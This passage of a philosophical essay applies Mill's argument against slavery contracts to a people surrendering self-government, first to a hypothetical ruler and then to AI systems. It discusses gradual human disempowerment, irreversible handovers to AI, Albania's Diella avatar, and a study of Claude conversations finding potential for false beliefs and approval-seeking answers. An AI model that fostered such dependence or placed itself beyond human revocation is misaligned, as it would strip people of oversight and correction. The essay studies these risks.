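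### What carries over

Mill's point about evidence also applies fairly well to a people. He describes how people came to want rulers who were their "tenants or delegates, revocable at their pleasure". If citizens can dismiss a government and don't, that is some evidence that they can bear it. Once the harbour master has abolished elections, their silence is much weaker evidence, since they may be quiet only because they can't remove him.

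This evidence was always weaker for a people than for one man, because re-electing a government shows only that most voters can bear it, whereas a labourer who keeps coming to work shows that he himself can bear the job. The loss of evidence also gets worse with time, because the membership of a people changes. Suppose that 2% of the republic's adults die each year and the same number of young people come of age. Even if nobody changes his mind, the citizens who voted for the harbour master will be a minority of the adults within ten years, and only about a third after thirty. Most of the harbour master's later subjects would be different people from those who chose him, whereas the slave's later self is the same person who sold himself.

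Mill's point about purpose also applies to a people, though the purpose is different. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill gives two reasons why popular government looks after people's interests better than other kinds. A person's rights are safe only if he is able and willing to stand up for them himself, and a country prospers more when more of its people put their energy into its affairs. He also thinks that taking part in government improves people's minds and characters. If these are the reasons for letting a people govern itself, a vote to give up self-government defeats the purpose of allowing it, just as selling oneself into slavery defeats the purpose of leaving a person free.

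Mill's remark that nobody can be "free not to be free" doesn't help here either. A people can consistently have either a continuing power to rule itself or a self-embracing power to end its own rule, so we can't settle by logic which it should have.

### Six brothers sell the other four

Mill distrusted the word "self-government" because the people who exercise power are not always the people subject to it. He says that self-government is in fact the government "of each by all the rest". He adds that the will of the people means, in practice, the will of the majority, or of those who get themselves accepted as the majority.

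So the vote for the harbour master is more like six brothers selling themselves and their four other brothers than like a man selling himself. The four may object that they never agreed, and we don't need a special argument about slavery to see that they are right.

Mill's liberty principle applies directly to the vote, because the 600,000 are doing something to other people as well as to themselves. Someone could stop them for the sake of the 400,000, without claiming that the majority has misjudged its own interests.

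Mill says in *On Liberty* that a person "ought not to be free to do as he likes in acting for another", on the pretext that the other's affairs are his own. He mainly means fathers who treat their children as parts of themselves, but a majority makes the same mistake when it talks about giving up "our" freedom.

Mill applies this idea to voting in the tenth chapter of *Considerations*, where he argues that nobody can have a moral right to power over others, and that anyone who holds such power holds it as a trust. Voting is power over others, so a voter should no more consult his private wishes than a juror should. If the vote belonged to the voter like his house, Mill asks, how could we blame him for selling it? A citizen who is tired of politics and wants the harbour master to take over therefore can't say that he is deciding only his own fate.

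### Losing a vote and losing the vote

This objection on behalf of the dissenters may seem to rule out ordinary majority voting too, because every election binds people who voted the other way. If a tax passes by 600,000 votes to 400,000, the losers still have to pay it. A democracy could hardly pass a law if everyone had to agree to it.

Mill's principle doesn't have this result, because Mill says that harm to others is needed to justify interference but doesn't always justify it. For example, a man who wins a job in a crowded profession disappoints the other candidates, and society rightly lets him. So the 400,000 have to show that this defeat does them a kind of harm that an ordinary defeat doesn't.

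The opponents of the tax can try to repeal it next year, and in the meantime the majority has some reason to treat them decently, since it may need their votes. The opponents of the harbour master lose their protection against everything he and his successors may do later. Mill thinks this loss is dangerous even when rulers mean well. He believed that the Parliament of his day sincerely wanted to help the working classes, who had almost no direct share in choosing it, but he doubted that its members ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". He thought almost every leading member of both Houses was convinced that employers were entirely right about strikes.

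It matters that the vote is irrevocable, both for the lost evidence and because a minority that can never vote again has no reliable way to make its rulers notice when something is hurting it.

The majority could also complain of a loss. If the constitution forbids the surrender, 600,000 people can't have the ruler they want on the terms they want, and some of them may never have agreed to the constitution. This loss is real but limited, because they can still elect the harbour master, follow his advice and re-elect him for as long as he lives. Their position is much like that of the steward who serves at will.

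It is less obvious who would declare such a vote void. A slavery contract comes before a judge who isn't a party to it, but the harbour master may appoint the judges. Calling the vote void must therefore mean only that nobody owes him obedience because of it, and that soldiers and officials can't use it to justify force against citizens who want their elections back. It doesn't follow that a neighbouring country may invade to restore the elections. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), quote Mill's remark about the Mormons that he knew of no community with "a right to force another to be civilized".

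### At a great man's feet

In *Considerations*, Mill makes a separate argument against giving up self-government that doesn't depend on dissenters. He published the book two years after *On Liberty* and says in the preface that he had been working towards its principles for most of his life. Turner, in *The Argument of Mill's On Liberty*, reads *On Liberty* as an example of the approach to designing institutions that Mill takes in *Considerations*. So it is reasonable to use the two books together, as long as we remember that they give different reasons.

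In his first chapter, Mill says that a form of government can last only if the people will accept it, do what is needed to preserve it, and do what it requires of them. A people may like free government and still lose it because they are too lazy or timid to defend it, or because someone cheats them out of it. In a moment of discouragement or panic, or in "a fit of enthusiasm for an individual", they may surrender their liberties to a great man or "trust him with powers which enable him to subvert their institutions". The second mistake is probably more common, because it doesn't look like a surrender at the time.

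Mill had a recent example in France, though he names nobody here. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power there in December 1851, arrested many of his opponents, and then won a plebiscite by more than ten to one. A year later another plebiscite made him emperor.

The panic and enthusiasm in this passage recall the traveller at the bridge, whom an official may hold back when the traveller is too excited to think properly. A soft paternalist could therefore argue that a frightened people hasn't really chosen its dictator. But that argument would cover only frightened peoples, and the republic's campaign was calm. Mill's one comment on a single vote that ends freedom is similarly limited. He says that an "unfairly obtained" popular vote could destroy a Greek city's freedom for a time, because thugs or bribes might sway the voters, but he doesn't say what to think if the vote is fair.

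Mill says that people who are prone to surrender to a great man are "more or less unfit for liberty" and unlikely to enjoy it for long, but he does not say that such a surrender is void. He is predicting what will happen to them, though a hostile reader could use the prediction to justify ruling them.

### The good despot

In his third chapter, Mill attacks a saying he thought common in England, that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He first points out that a good despot would have to be "all-seeing" as well as kind. The despot would need to know in detail what every official was doing in every district, or else be able to pick out enough honest and capable people to do the work for him. He would also have only twenty-four hours in a day, a limit that would matter less if the ruler were an AI system.

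Then Mill grants all of this for the sake of argument, and asks what would happen to the people:

1. Under absolute power, nobody but the ruler has any say in public affairs.
2. Most people don't take the trouble to think hard about something unless their thinking may have some practical effect.
3. So most people will stop thinking about public affairs, apart from a few scholars and the officials who work for the ruler.
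4. People also come to care about things by doing something for them, so they will stop caring about their country.
5. They will turn to money and private amusements, and the country will decline.

The second step matters most, and it causes Mill some trouble. A single vote among a million has hardly any practical effect either, so a voter might decide that thinking about politics isn't worth the effort. Mill answers that citizens should do more than vote. In the best government, every citizen at least occasionally has to carry out some public function personally, "local or general". In *On Liberty*, he makes a similar case for juries and town councils, which take people out of the "narrow circle of personal and family selfishness" and get them used to managing things together. If he is right, a republic whose citizens do nothing more than vote every five years gets much less of this benefit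 than he hoped.

Mill's historical evidence is rather weak. He compares the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, the Italian republics and the free towns of Flanders with the feudal monarchies, and Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria and pre-revolutionary France. The free states were more prosperous, but many of them were also trading states, and trade may have made them both rich and hard to rule. Mill doesn't try to separate the effects of freedom from those of trade.

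Mill also makes the more surprising claim that in a fairly advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. He says that nearly two generations of Augustus's mild rule wore down the Romans, who might otherwise have had enough spirit left to rebel against Tiberius. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the harbour master's subjects will have had no practice in opposing anyone when his successor turns out to be cruel.

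Perhaps the harbour master could avoid all this by hardly using his power. He might permit a free press, let towns manage their own affairs and consult an elected council, while keeping the last word for himself. Mill says this would remove many of the evils of despotism, but public opinion would revive and sooner or later turn against him. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he didn't, he would be in a permanent struggle with the people, which he was bound to lose.

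Until then, the citizens would know that he could take their liberties back whenever he liked. Mill says they could never forget that they were "legally slaves, though of a prudent or indulgent master". This is the closest he comes to applying the slavery argument to a people. He objects here to a power that the ruler isn't using, though partly because the people can't forget it. He therefore saw what was wrong with a kindly master, even if, as Lovett argues, his definition of liberty in *On Liberty* leaves this problem out.

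This argument against despotism applies equally whether the despot inherited his throne or every citizen asked him to rule. So it is about which government a country should have, and by itself it doesn't show that a people has no right to choose a bad one.

### Dictators for a time

Mill doesn't condemn every transfer of absolute power. In extreme emergencies, he says, free nations have sometimes chosen a temporary dictator to solve problems that milder means couldn't. He thinks even a temporary dictatorship is excusable only if the dictator uses all his power to remove whatever keeps the nation from enjoying its freedom.

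Mill's examples are Solon and Pittacus. Solon received special powers in Athens in the early sixth century BC, when debt had driven many poor Athenians into slavery. He cancelled debts, banned loans that used the borrower's own person as security, and then left the city. Pittacus ruled Mytilene, where nobles were feuding, and gave up his power after about ten years.

Mill's exception seems to let a people give up its freedom for a while in order to have more of it later. This fits awkwardly with the rule that seemed to explain his view of slavery contracts, under which a person can't bind himself to total obedience even for five years, although he might be freer afterwards. The exception is closer to the freedom-maximizing reading than anything in the slavery passage is.

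A difference between the two cases may explain this. A dictator takes over public affairs but, unless he is also a tyrant, lets people choose their own work, friends and daily routine, whereas the five-year slave's master can interfere in every part of his life. The emergency may also help explain it, because somebody has to give orders if an enemy fleet is blockading the port, and Mill already thinks that society may compel people to contribute to the common defence.

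A temporary dictatorship is safe only if it actually ends. Suppose the republic gives the harbour master full powers for two years to break the blockade. If the assembly keeps meeting and votes the soldiers' pay every month, his powers will probably end on time. The citizens have delegated their power, because they keep both the authority and the practical ability to take it back. If the harbour master instead pays the soldiers himself and appoints the judges who decide whether the emergency is over, the citizens have surrendered their power, even if the law sets an end date.

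### Surrender without a vote

A people can also lose the ability to govern itself without deciding to. At the end of *On Liberty*, Mill describes how this might happen, in a discussion of state services that he says doesn't strictly belong to the subject of liberty. He imagines that the government runs the railways, banks, insurance offices, universities and charities, and that everyone who works in them depends on it for promotion. The country could then have a free press and an elected legislature and still be free only "in name".

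Mill thinks the danger grows as the administration gets better. When reformers in the 1850s wanted to choose civil servants by competitive examination, opponents objected that government work would never attract the best people. Mill found this objection strange, because he worried that it might. If all the ablest people worked for the state, everyone else would look to them "for direction and dictation in all they had to do".

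Nobody outside the bureaucracy would then know enough to criticise it, and nobody could replace it. In Russia, Mill says, the Czar could send any one official to Siberia but couldn't govern without the officials as a body. They blocked his decrees by not carrying them out. A revolution wouldn't help, since the new ruler would have to give his orders to the same people. Mill adds that the officials would be as much slaves of their organisation as the public would be.

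The slavery argument doesn't easily apply to this case, because there is no single act that a court could refuse to enforce. The voters keep the legal authority to dismiss everyone, and each decision to let the state run one more service may have been sensible. But Mill's idea about evidence still applies. If the steward may leave at any time but has forgotten how to live anywhere else, his staying is weak evidence that he wants to stay. Likewise, voters who keep a bureaucracy because nobody else can run the waterworks haven't shown that they are content with it.

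Mill's remedy is to spread power as widely as efficiency allows, while collecting information at the centre and sending it out again. A central office might learn how each town runs its poor relief and tell the others what worked, but its only power over local officials would be to make them obey the general law. Mill also insists that there always be people outside the government who are as able as those inside it, and that they need real work to learn from. Under local control, some towns would do worse than they would under a good central office. He accepts that the right balance is largely a matter of detail and gives no rule for finding it.

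### Whom Mill would rule without asking

Mill did not think every people had a right to govern itself which it could never lose, though these arguments might suggest that he did. In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that despotism is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided it aims at their improvement and actually achieves it.

Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, applied this view to a large part of the world. In *Considerations* he counts India among the countries still far from ready for representative government. For such countries, he says, rule by a more advanced nation is as legitimate as any other government if it does most to help them advance. But he thought Britain should let settler colonies such as Canada and Australia separate if they deliberately wanted to after giving the best form of union a full trial.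 He doesn't propose asking Indians whether they want to govern themselves, and would have them wait until their rulers judge them ready.

Mill thinks foreigners will find this hard. They don't know the country, he says, and tend to trust whoever flatters them. He even writes that government of one people by another "does not and cannot exist", because the most a nation can do is appoint some of its best men to look after the other. But he sees this as a reason to organise colonial rule more carefully, not to give it up.

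Scholars disagree about how damaging this is. Among the critics Chiu and Taylor discuss, Mehta objects that Mill put progress before consent, and Pitts objects that he avoided asking whether colonial rule was bound to be abused. Chiu and Taylor reply that Mill had a serious theory of how despotism should end. A legitimate despot must first teach obedience and steady work. They report that Mill thought even personal slavery might be justified at this earliest stage. The despot should then govern by general laws, so that people learn to manage their own affairs. Finally, he should prepare them to resist tyranny and run their own institutions, so that they no longer need him.

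They also identify the theory's main weakness, which is that few despots would want to do this. Mill's answer, they say, is underdeveloped and relies partly on a faith in disinterested experts. The East India Company's officials would have judged whether India still needed them. Mill refused to trust a husband or an employer in that position, and it is hard to see why he trusted these officials.

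Mill was also cautious about majorities at home. He saw two dangers in representative democracy: low intelligence in Parliament and in the public opinion that controls it, and a majority from a single class making laws in its own interest. Lederman argues that Mill used the language of empire to describe much of the English working class as barbarians within the country, whose rise to power would threaten civilisation.

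Arneson (1982), in *Democracy and Liberty in Mill's Theory of Government*, thinks Mill's limits on majority rule are inconsistent with *On Liberty* because Mill defends them on paternalistic grounds. But part of Mill's case isn't paternalistic, since a majority harms other people when it passes laws in its own class interest or governs them stupidly. Arneson's objection is strongest where the limits are supposed to protect the majority from its own foolishness or improve the voters themselves.

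Mill believed in self-government because he thought it benefited people, and he was willing to withhold it where he thought it would not. This is the important point for the harbour master's vote.

The harbour master could use this to argue that he is entitled to rule, but the argument fails on Mill's own terms. Mill says that a people who lay their liberties at a great man's feet are unfit for liberty, and that a people unfit for liberty may have a despot, so the vote for the harbour master would prove his right to rule. But Mill also says that compelling people for their own good is no longer acceptable once persuasion can guide them to improve, and a country that has just held a long public debate about its constitution has clearly reached that point. Mill also accepts a despot only if he is working to end his own rule, and the harbour master wants to pass his on.

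### What the extended argument needs

Mill's argument against slavery contracts therefore doesn't show by itself that a people can't vote away its self-government. The following argument does better, and nearly all of it comes from other things Mill wrote:

1. The people are capable of governing themselves.
2. The vote gives a ruler power over some people who haven't agreed to it.
3. It leaves them no say in government and no reliable way to get one back.
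4. This is a serious harm to them, even if the ruler means well.
5. The harm outweighs what the majority loses if nobody will enforce its choice.
6. So society may treat the vote as void, without overruling anyone for his own good.

Mill would not have applied the first premise to all peoples. Someone who uses the argument today should drop his ranking of peoples, since he never found a judge of fitness who had no stake in the answer. The third premise separates surrender from delegation, and is often the hardest to establish because rulers rarely announce that they can't be removed. The fifth premise is a judgement about consequences. It seems right for the harbour master, whose supporters can keep electing him, but it would be less clear if the country couldn't survive without a permanent commander.

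The slavery passage adds little to this argument, which is about harm to others. The passage would matter more if all million citizens signed. If the harbour master could then direct nearly everything they did, each of them would have made something like a slavery contract, and Mill's argument would apply to them individually. If he took over only the government and left their private lives alone, the comparison would be much weaker. We would need a further premise, that the purpose of letting people rule themselves is that they go on doing it. The evidence for that premise is Mill's claim about what passivity does to people. But the unanimity wouldn't last long, because at 2% a year, about 20,000 people who had never signed would come of age in the first year.

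## Handing a society's decisions to AI systems

Suppose the republic's citizens propose to put an AI system in charge instead of the harbour master. It could read every report from every district and would never sleep, so it would come closer than any man to the "all-seeing" despot whom Mill thought impossible. It might also have no wish to rule. These qualities make little difference to Mill's slavery argument, which concerns what the seller gives up rather than what the master is like.

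A government can also use AI in more limited ways, such as for advice or one kind of paperwork. Whether Mill's argument counts against an arrangement depends first on whether the people can take back the power to decide, and then on how long the arrangement lasts, how much it covers, how freely people entered it and whom it binds.

### Delegation or surrender

An arrangement with an AI system, like one with a temporary dictator, is delegation rather than surrender only if the people keep both the authority and the practical ability to end it.

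*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) classifies an AI agent as delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorization to act on that person's behalf which the person can revoke. If nobody holds one, the agent is autonomous, even if people originally gave it its goals. The paper is about personal assistants and reports no experiments, but its test also works for governments. If citizens can no longer change or cancel an AI system's instructions, they hold no mandate over it, so having written those instructions does not mean they still rule.

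Dias Ferreira distinguishes the power to revoke an agent's mandate from the practical power to shut the agent down, and notes that different parties can hold these powers, as when a company runs an agent for a customer.

A hypothetical town council hires a company's AI system to run its waterworks and may cancel the contract at any time. Running the pumps without AI takes 60 trained operators. The council has kept six and can train six more a year, so it would need nine years to replace the system with operators. Under Dias Ferreira's test, this is still delegation because the council can revoke the system's mandate. But the town can't go nine years without water, so in practice the council has surrendered the decision. A rival company might take over within a month, but the council would still rely on AI.

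A town could also keep the ability to switch off an AI system but lose the legal authority to do so. If a law made the system's control of the town's water permanent, an engineer with a key to the server room might still be able to switch it off, but the town's independence would then depend on that engineer's willingness to break the law.

### Four arrangements

The questions give different answers for these four cases:

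- A parliament buys an AI system's advice on the budget. Its members vote on every measure, and the contract ends each December unless they renew it.
- A government lets an AI system run one public function, such as awarding contracts, under a minister who can overrule it.
- A referendum gives an AI system final authority over laws, courts and police, and abolishes every procedure for repealing the change.
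- Firms, officials and families rely a little more on AI every year, until people decide very little for themselves. Nobody ever proposes this or votes on it.

| | Yearly adviser | One function under a minister | Handover with no repeal | Growing reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people take the decisions back? | Yes | Yes, if officials can still do the work | No | In law, yes; in practice, less each year |
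| How permanent is it? | One year | Until a government ends it | For ever, by design | It has no end date |
| How complete is it? | Advice only | One function | All of government | Perhaps most of public and private life |
| How voluntary is it? | Fully | As much as any government policy | A majority votes for it, without experience of it | People choose most of the steps but not the result |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | People who deal with that function | Everyone, including opponents and later generations | Everyone, including people who avoid AI |
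| Soft-paternalist reading | No objection | No objection if the public knows how it works | Objects that nobody could judge it in advance | Has no single act of consent to examine |
| Freedom-maximizing reading | Accepts it if the advice helps | Accepts it if people gain more than they lose | Depends on a forecast | Depends on a forecast |
| Self-defeat reading | No objection | No objection while the government can end it | Finds no protection for a vote that ends self-rule | Sees the purpose fail, but has no act to refuse |

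### Advice and a virtual minister

The budget adviser binds nobody, so none of the readings gives a reason to object to it. Members could drop it if they found its advice useless, so their renewing it each year is the kind of evidence Mill valued.

That evidence gets weaker if the members stop checking the system's advice. If they adopt all 500 of its recommendations in a year, the advice may have been excellent, or parliament may no longer employ anyone able to judge it. They could find out by asking their staff to work out fifty of the answers before seeing the system's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which politicians still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is.

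Albania has introduced AI into one public function, though the government has so far done less than it first announced. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI-generated avatar that had started as an assistant on the government's website, as the minister for public procurement, which is the state's buying of goods and works. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award every public tender, and the government gave no details of human oversight. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone.

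The plan now looks more modest. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. Rama has also announced another system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he says anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". So Diella doesn't yet seem to award contracts by itself.

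If the government keeps to this version, it is delegating, because ministers can withdraw the system, officials can still do the work, and a company that loses a tender can find out why. The arrangement affects bidders and taxpayers who never agreed to it, but so do other government policies, and voters can remove the government.

It also matters who controls the system. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* cites a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project that the agency which created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, but if someone did rig the system, that person, rather than the machine, would have power over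 a losing bidder. Mill argued in *Considerations* that every executive task should be the duty of one particular individual, because nobody can be made to answer for what a board does. Nobody can prosecute Diella either, so a human minister has to answer for its decisions.

### A handover with no repeal

The dissenters and the young people who come of age after the referendum have the same complaint against it as they had against the harbour master. But the harbour master would have needed soldiers to arrest his opponents and clerks to collect the taxes, and they could have refused.

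Kulveit and colleagues think governments' dependence on their citizens does a great deal to keep them tolerable, even when they are undemocratic. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. If AI systems did the policing and AI-run businesses supplied the revenue, a state could manage without its citizens' cooperation.

The handover becomes irreversible in practice when disobedience no longer makes any difference. A clause that forbids repeal does not make it irreversible, because a country can repudiate its constitution if enough officials stop obeying it.

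Mill's remedy would therefore work only before the handover was complete. A court could declare the referendum void before anyone carried it out, and officials could refuse to give up control of the payroll and the police. After a full handover, the system would control the courts as well. A judge might still rule that the transfer was void, but nobody could enforce the ruling.

The soft-paternalist objection is stronger against this referendum than against selling oneself, because a man thinking of selling himself can at least talk to slaves, whereas nobody has lived under government by AI. The voters would be making the kind of irrevocable decision without experience that Mill warned against in the *Principles*. A country could try the system for twenty years first, and the objection would weaken with each year that went well. On the self-defeat reading, a successful trial would make no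 difference, because the permanent handover would still end self-government.

### Growing reliance without a decision

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their society without anyone proposing it. They observe that economies, cultures and governments now serve human interests fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the institutions' need for people to keep them running. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Firms that need workers and customers, and governments that need taxpayers, have to treat them reasonably well.

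The process runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more and more work, including making decisions.
2. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals.
3. Fewer people train for work that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to replace.
4. People earn less from work, so they have less influence as workers, customers and taxpayers.
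5. Institutions therefore have less reason to serve people, and drift towards other ends.

Firms and ministries can bring this about just by following their own incentives, without any AI system plotting against anyone. The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they then rely for their living on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens.

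People might become richer than they are now and still have little influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

Mill had a similar worry about an overly capable bureaucracy, but his bureaucrats were people whose families drank the same water as everyone else and who could refuse an order they found monstrous.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios of this kind are unlikely to unfold as described. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, roughly the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He objects that every feedback loop in their account makes matters worse and none provokes resistance, whereas conflict has often changed the course of a technology. How people interpret events also matters, since a false rumour can ruin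 a sound bank if enough customers believe it. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, so the process could branch or reverse.

Jedlička's objection that people will fight back is a good criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker one of it as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that the institutions people would use to resist are under the same pressures, though they think intervention is still possible. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so even if Jedlička is right, people have to resist while their labor is still needed. Neither paper measures how much influence people have lost so far, so it is hard to say how much time they have.

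### No contract to void

Growing reliance on AI, like the growth of Mill's bureaucracy, involves no single act that a court could void. It comes from thousands of small contracts, such as the council's agreement about the waterworks or a hospital's licence for software that reads X-rays. Each covers a limited job, and the buyer may be free to cancel it. A judge who struck one down would leave the rest in place, and the hospital might have no radiologists to go back to. Lovett's overworked father lost his freedom in a similar way, through a series of reasonable decisions.

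A soft paternalist can examine the consent behind each step, but nobody consented to the result. Some steps may also be less voluntary than they look. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI system can take over or shape decisions without the user's knowledge. On the freedom-maximizing reading, a court would compare people's freedom under two rules, but no single rule about contracts produces or prevents the outcome. On the self-defeat reading, people have lost what their freedom was for, but they did nothing that a court could refuse to uphold.

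Mill's advice to keep able people outside the bureaucracy, with real work to learn from, is more useful here than his argument about slavery. For the waterworks, this might mean paying more operators than the town strictly needs and having them run the pumps without the AI system for a week each year. A law requiring this wouldn't be paternalistic, because the council looks after other people's water as well as its own.

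Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures with a similar aim, including human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to subsidize human work. They expect these to delay the problem rather than solve it. Such rules cost money, so people have a reason to evade them, and a country that accepts the cost may fall behind one that doesn't.

### What continued use shows

Someone might reply that AI must suit the people who keep using it, since they can stop whenever they like. This reply draws on Mill's idea that continuing to choose something is evidence that it suits the person choosing it.

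Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some data on how far to trust that evidence in *Who's in Charge?*. They studied 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for each of three risks: that the user might form false beliefs, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or let it take over personal decisions and messages. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

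Sharma and colleagues call these dangers "potential" disempowerment because one can rarely tell from a transcript what a user really values. A doctor also has great influence over what patients believe and do, and may use it well. The researchers therefore looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three severe dangers, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These two rates probably understate actual harm, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. About 8%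 of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the dangers, compared with under 1% of those on software.

The users' own ratings bear more directly on Mill's idea. The researchers examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations more often than average when the potential for any of the dangers was moderate or severe, and also when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They approved much less often than average when there were signs that they had acted, or judged other people, against their own values.

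Continued use therefore seems to be better evidence about some harms than others. A man who sends his sister a cold message that Claude drafted, and then loses her friendship, can see the result. Some users in his position wrote "it wasn't me". A man whom Claude has encouraged to believe his neighbours are spying on him may be grateful to it. Unlike a slave, he can leave whenever he likes, but his reason for staying is a belief that the conversations strengthened. His approval may show that he finds the arrangement bearable, but it is poor evidence that the arrangement does him good.

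These findings don't mean that relying on AI usually harms people. Most conversations raised no such concern, and many of the high ratings may reflect good advice. Sharma and colleagues don't think that deferring to someone is harmful in itself, or that losing a skill always is. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Practical ability still matters, because that person would be in trouble if the satellites failed. The study covered one company's assistant and did not follow users from one conversation to the next, and people who give ratings may not be typical. The danger rates among rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why.

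Approval becomes even less reliable if companies use it to train their systems, because a system could then learn to win approval whether or not it helps. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite too much reliance to test a model of the kind that scores answers during training. Choosing the answers this model scored highest made little difference to how often Claude gave a disempowering answer.

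### The case for handing over

A defender of handing decisions to AI can accept all this and point out that people also judge badly without AI. If a system governed better than people do, the case for giving it power would be much stronger than any case for slavery, and some of Mill's own claims would support giving it power.

Mill thinks voters hold their power as a trust, so his point that people know their own lives best doesn't apply to government. A trustee who knows that someone else would manage an orphan's estate far better has a reason to step aside, and shouldn't keep the role for the practice. Likewise, if an AI system would save thousands of hospital patients a year, citizens shouldn't insist on making the decisions themselves to improve their own characters, because patients would die as a result.

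The citizens might also be freer. Kulveit and colleagues grant that AI-run government could bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In exchange, each citizen would give up a vote that almost never decides an election. One argument for making the change permanent is that a demagogue could otherwise persuade people to reverse it.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, objects even to an AI system that acts in humanity's best interests. Once the system decides better than people do, he argues, it will seem illogical for them to decide for themselves and get worse results. Humanity would then live under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who can't manage his own affairs. Krook assumes that losing autonomy is a harm for which no reward can compensate. In support, he recalls that American slave owners called their slaves happy,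 and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's answer shows that the owners misunderstood their slaves, but not that nobody could be content under wise direction. Mill, as a utilitarian, can't simply adopt Krook's assumption.

The soft-paternalist reading gives citizens good reason to insist on a long trial before a handover, but it provides no objection to the handover if the trial succeeds and they still want to go ahead.

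On the freedom-maximizing reading, the answer depends on how likely the system is to work well. Suppose an ordinary person enjoys 4 units of freedom a year on the invented scale. A permanent handover would raise this to 5.5 if the system worked well and reduce it to 0 if it didn't. A revocable arrangement would give people 5.4 if the system worked well and 3.5 if it didn't. The first figure is slightly below 5.5 because people would spend some time supervising the system, and the second is below 4 because they would suffer some damage before switching it off.

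| Chance that the system works well | No AI government | Permanent handover | Revocable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4.95 | 5.21 |
| 99% | 4 | 5.45 | 5.38 |

At a 90% chance of success, the permanent handover is better than doing without AI but worse than the revocable arrangement. Above about 97%, it becomes the best choice. So this reading favours the revocable arrangement as long as people have serious doubts about the system, but it supports permanent handover if they are confident enough.

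On the self-defeat reading, Mill's argument can count against handing private decisions even to a system that forecasts perfectly. If society leaves adults free so that they can direct their own lives, a system that chose their work, friends and opinions would defeat that purpose, however well it chose. Mill comes close to discussing this in his chapter on individuality. He admits that a man might be "guided in some good path" without using his own judgement, and asks what he would then be worth as a human being. He also imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try lawsuits, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own day for them.

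As with the harbour master, this answer is weaker if the system takes over only the government. It then depends on Mill's claim about what political passivity does to people, but people with no part in government might put more energy into music or their children.

Mill's defence of free discussion suggests another answer, which doesn't depend on any of the three readings. He says that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". The belief that an AI system governs better than people needs the same safeguard. People can reasonably act on it while they can still examine the system's decisions and change course if they find mistakes. The 99% in the table is an estimate, and after a permanent handover, people who discovered it was wrong could do nothing about it.
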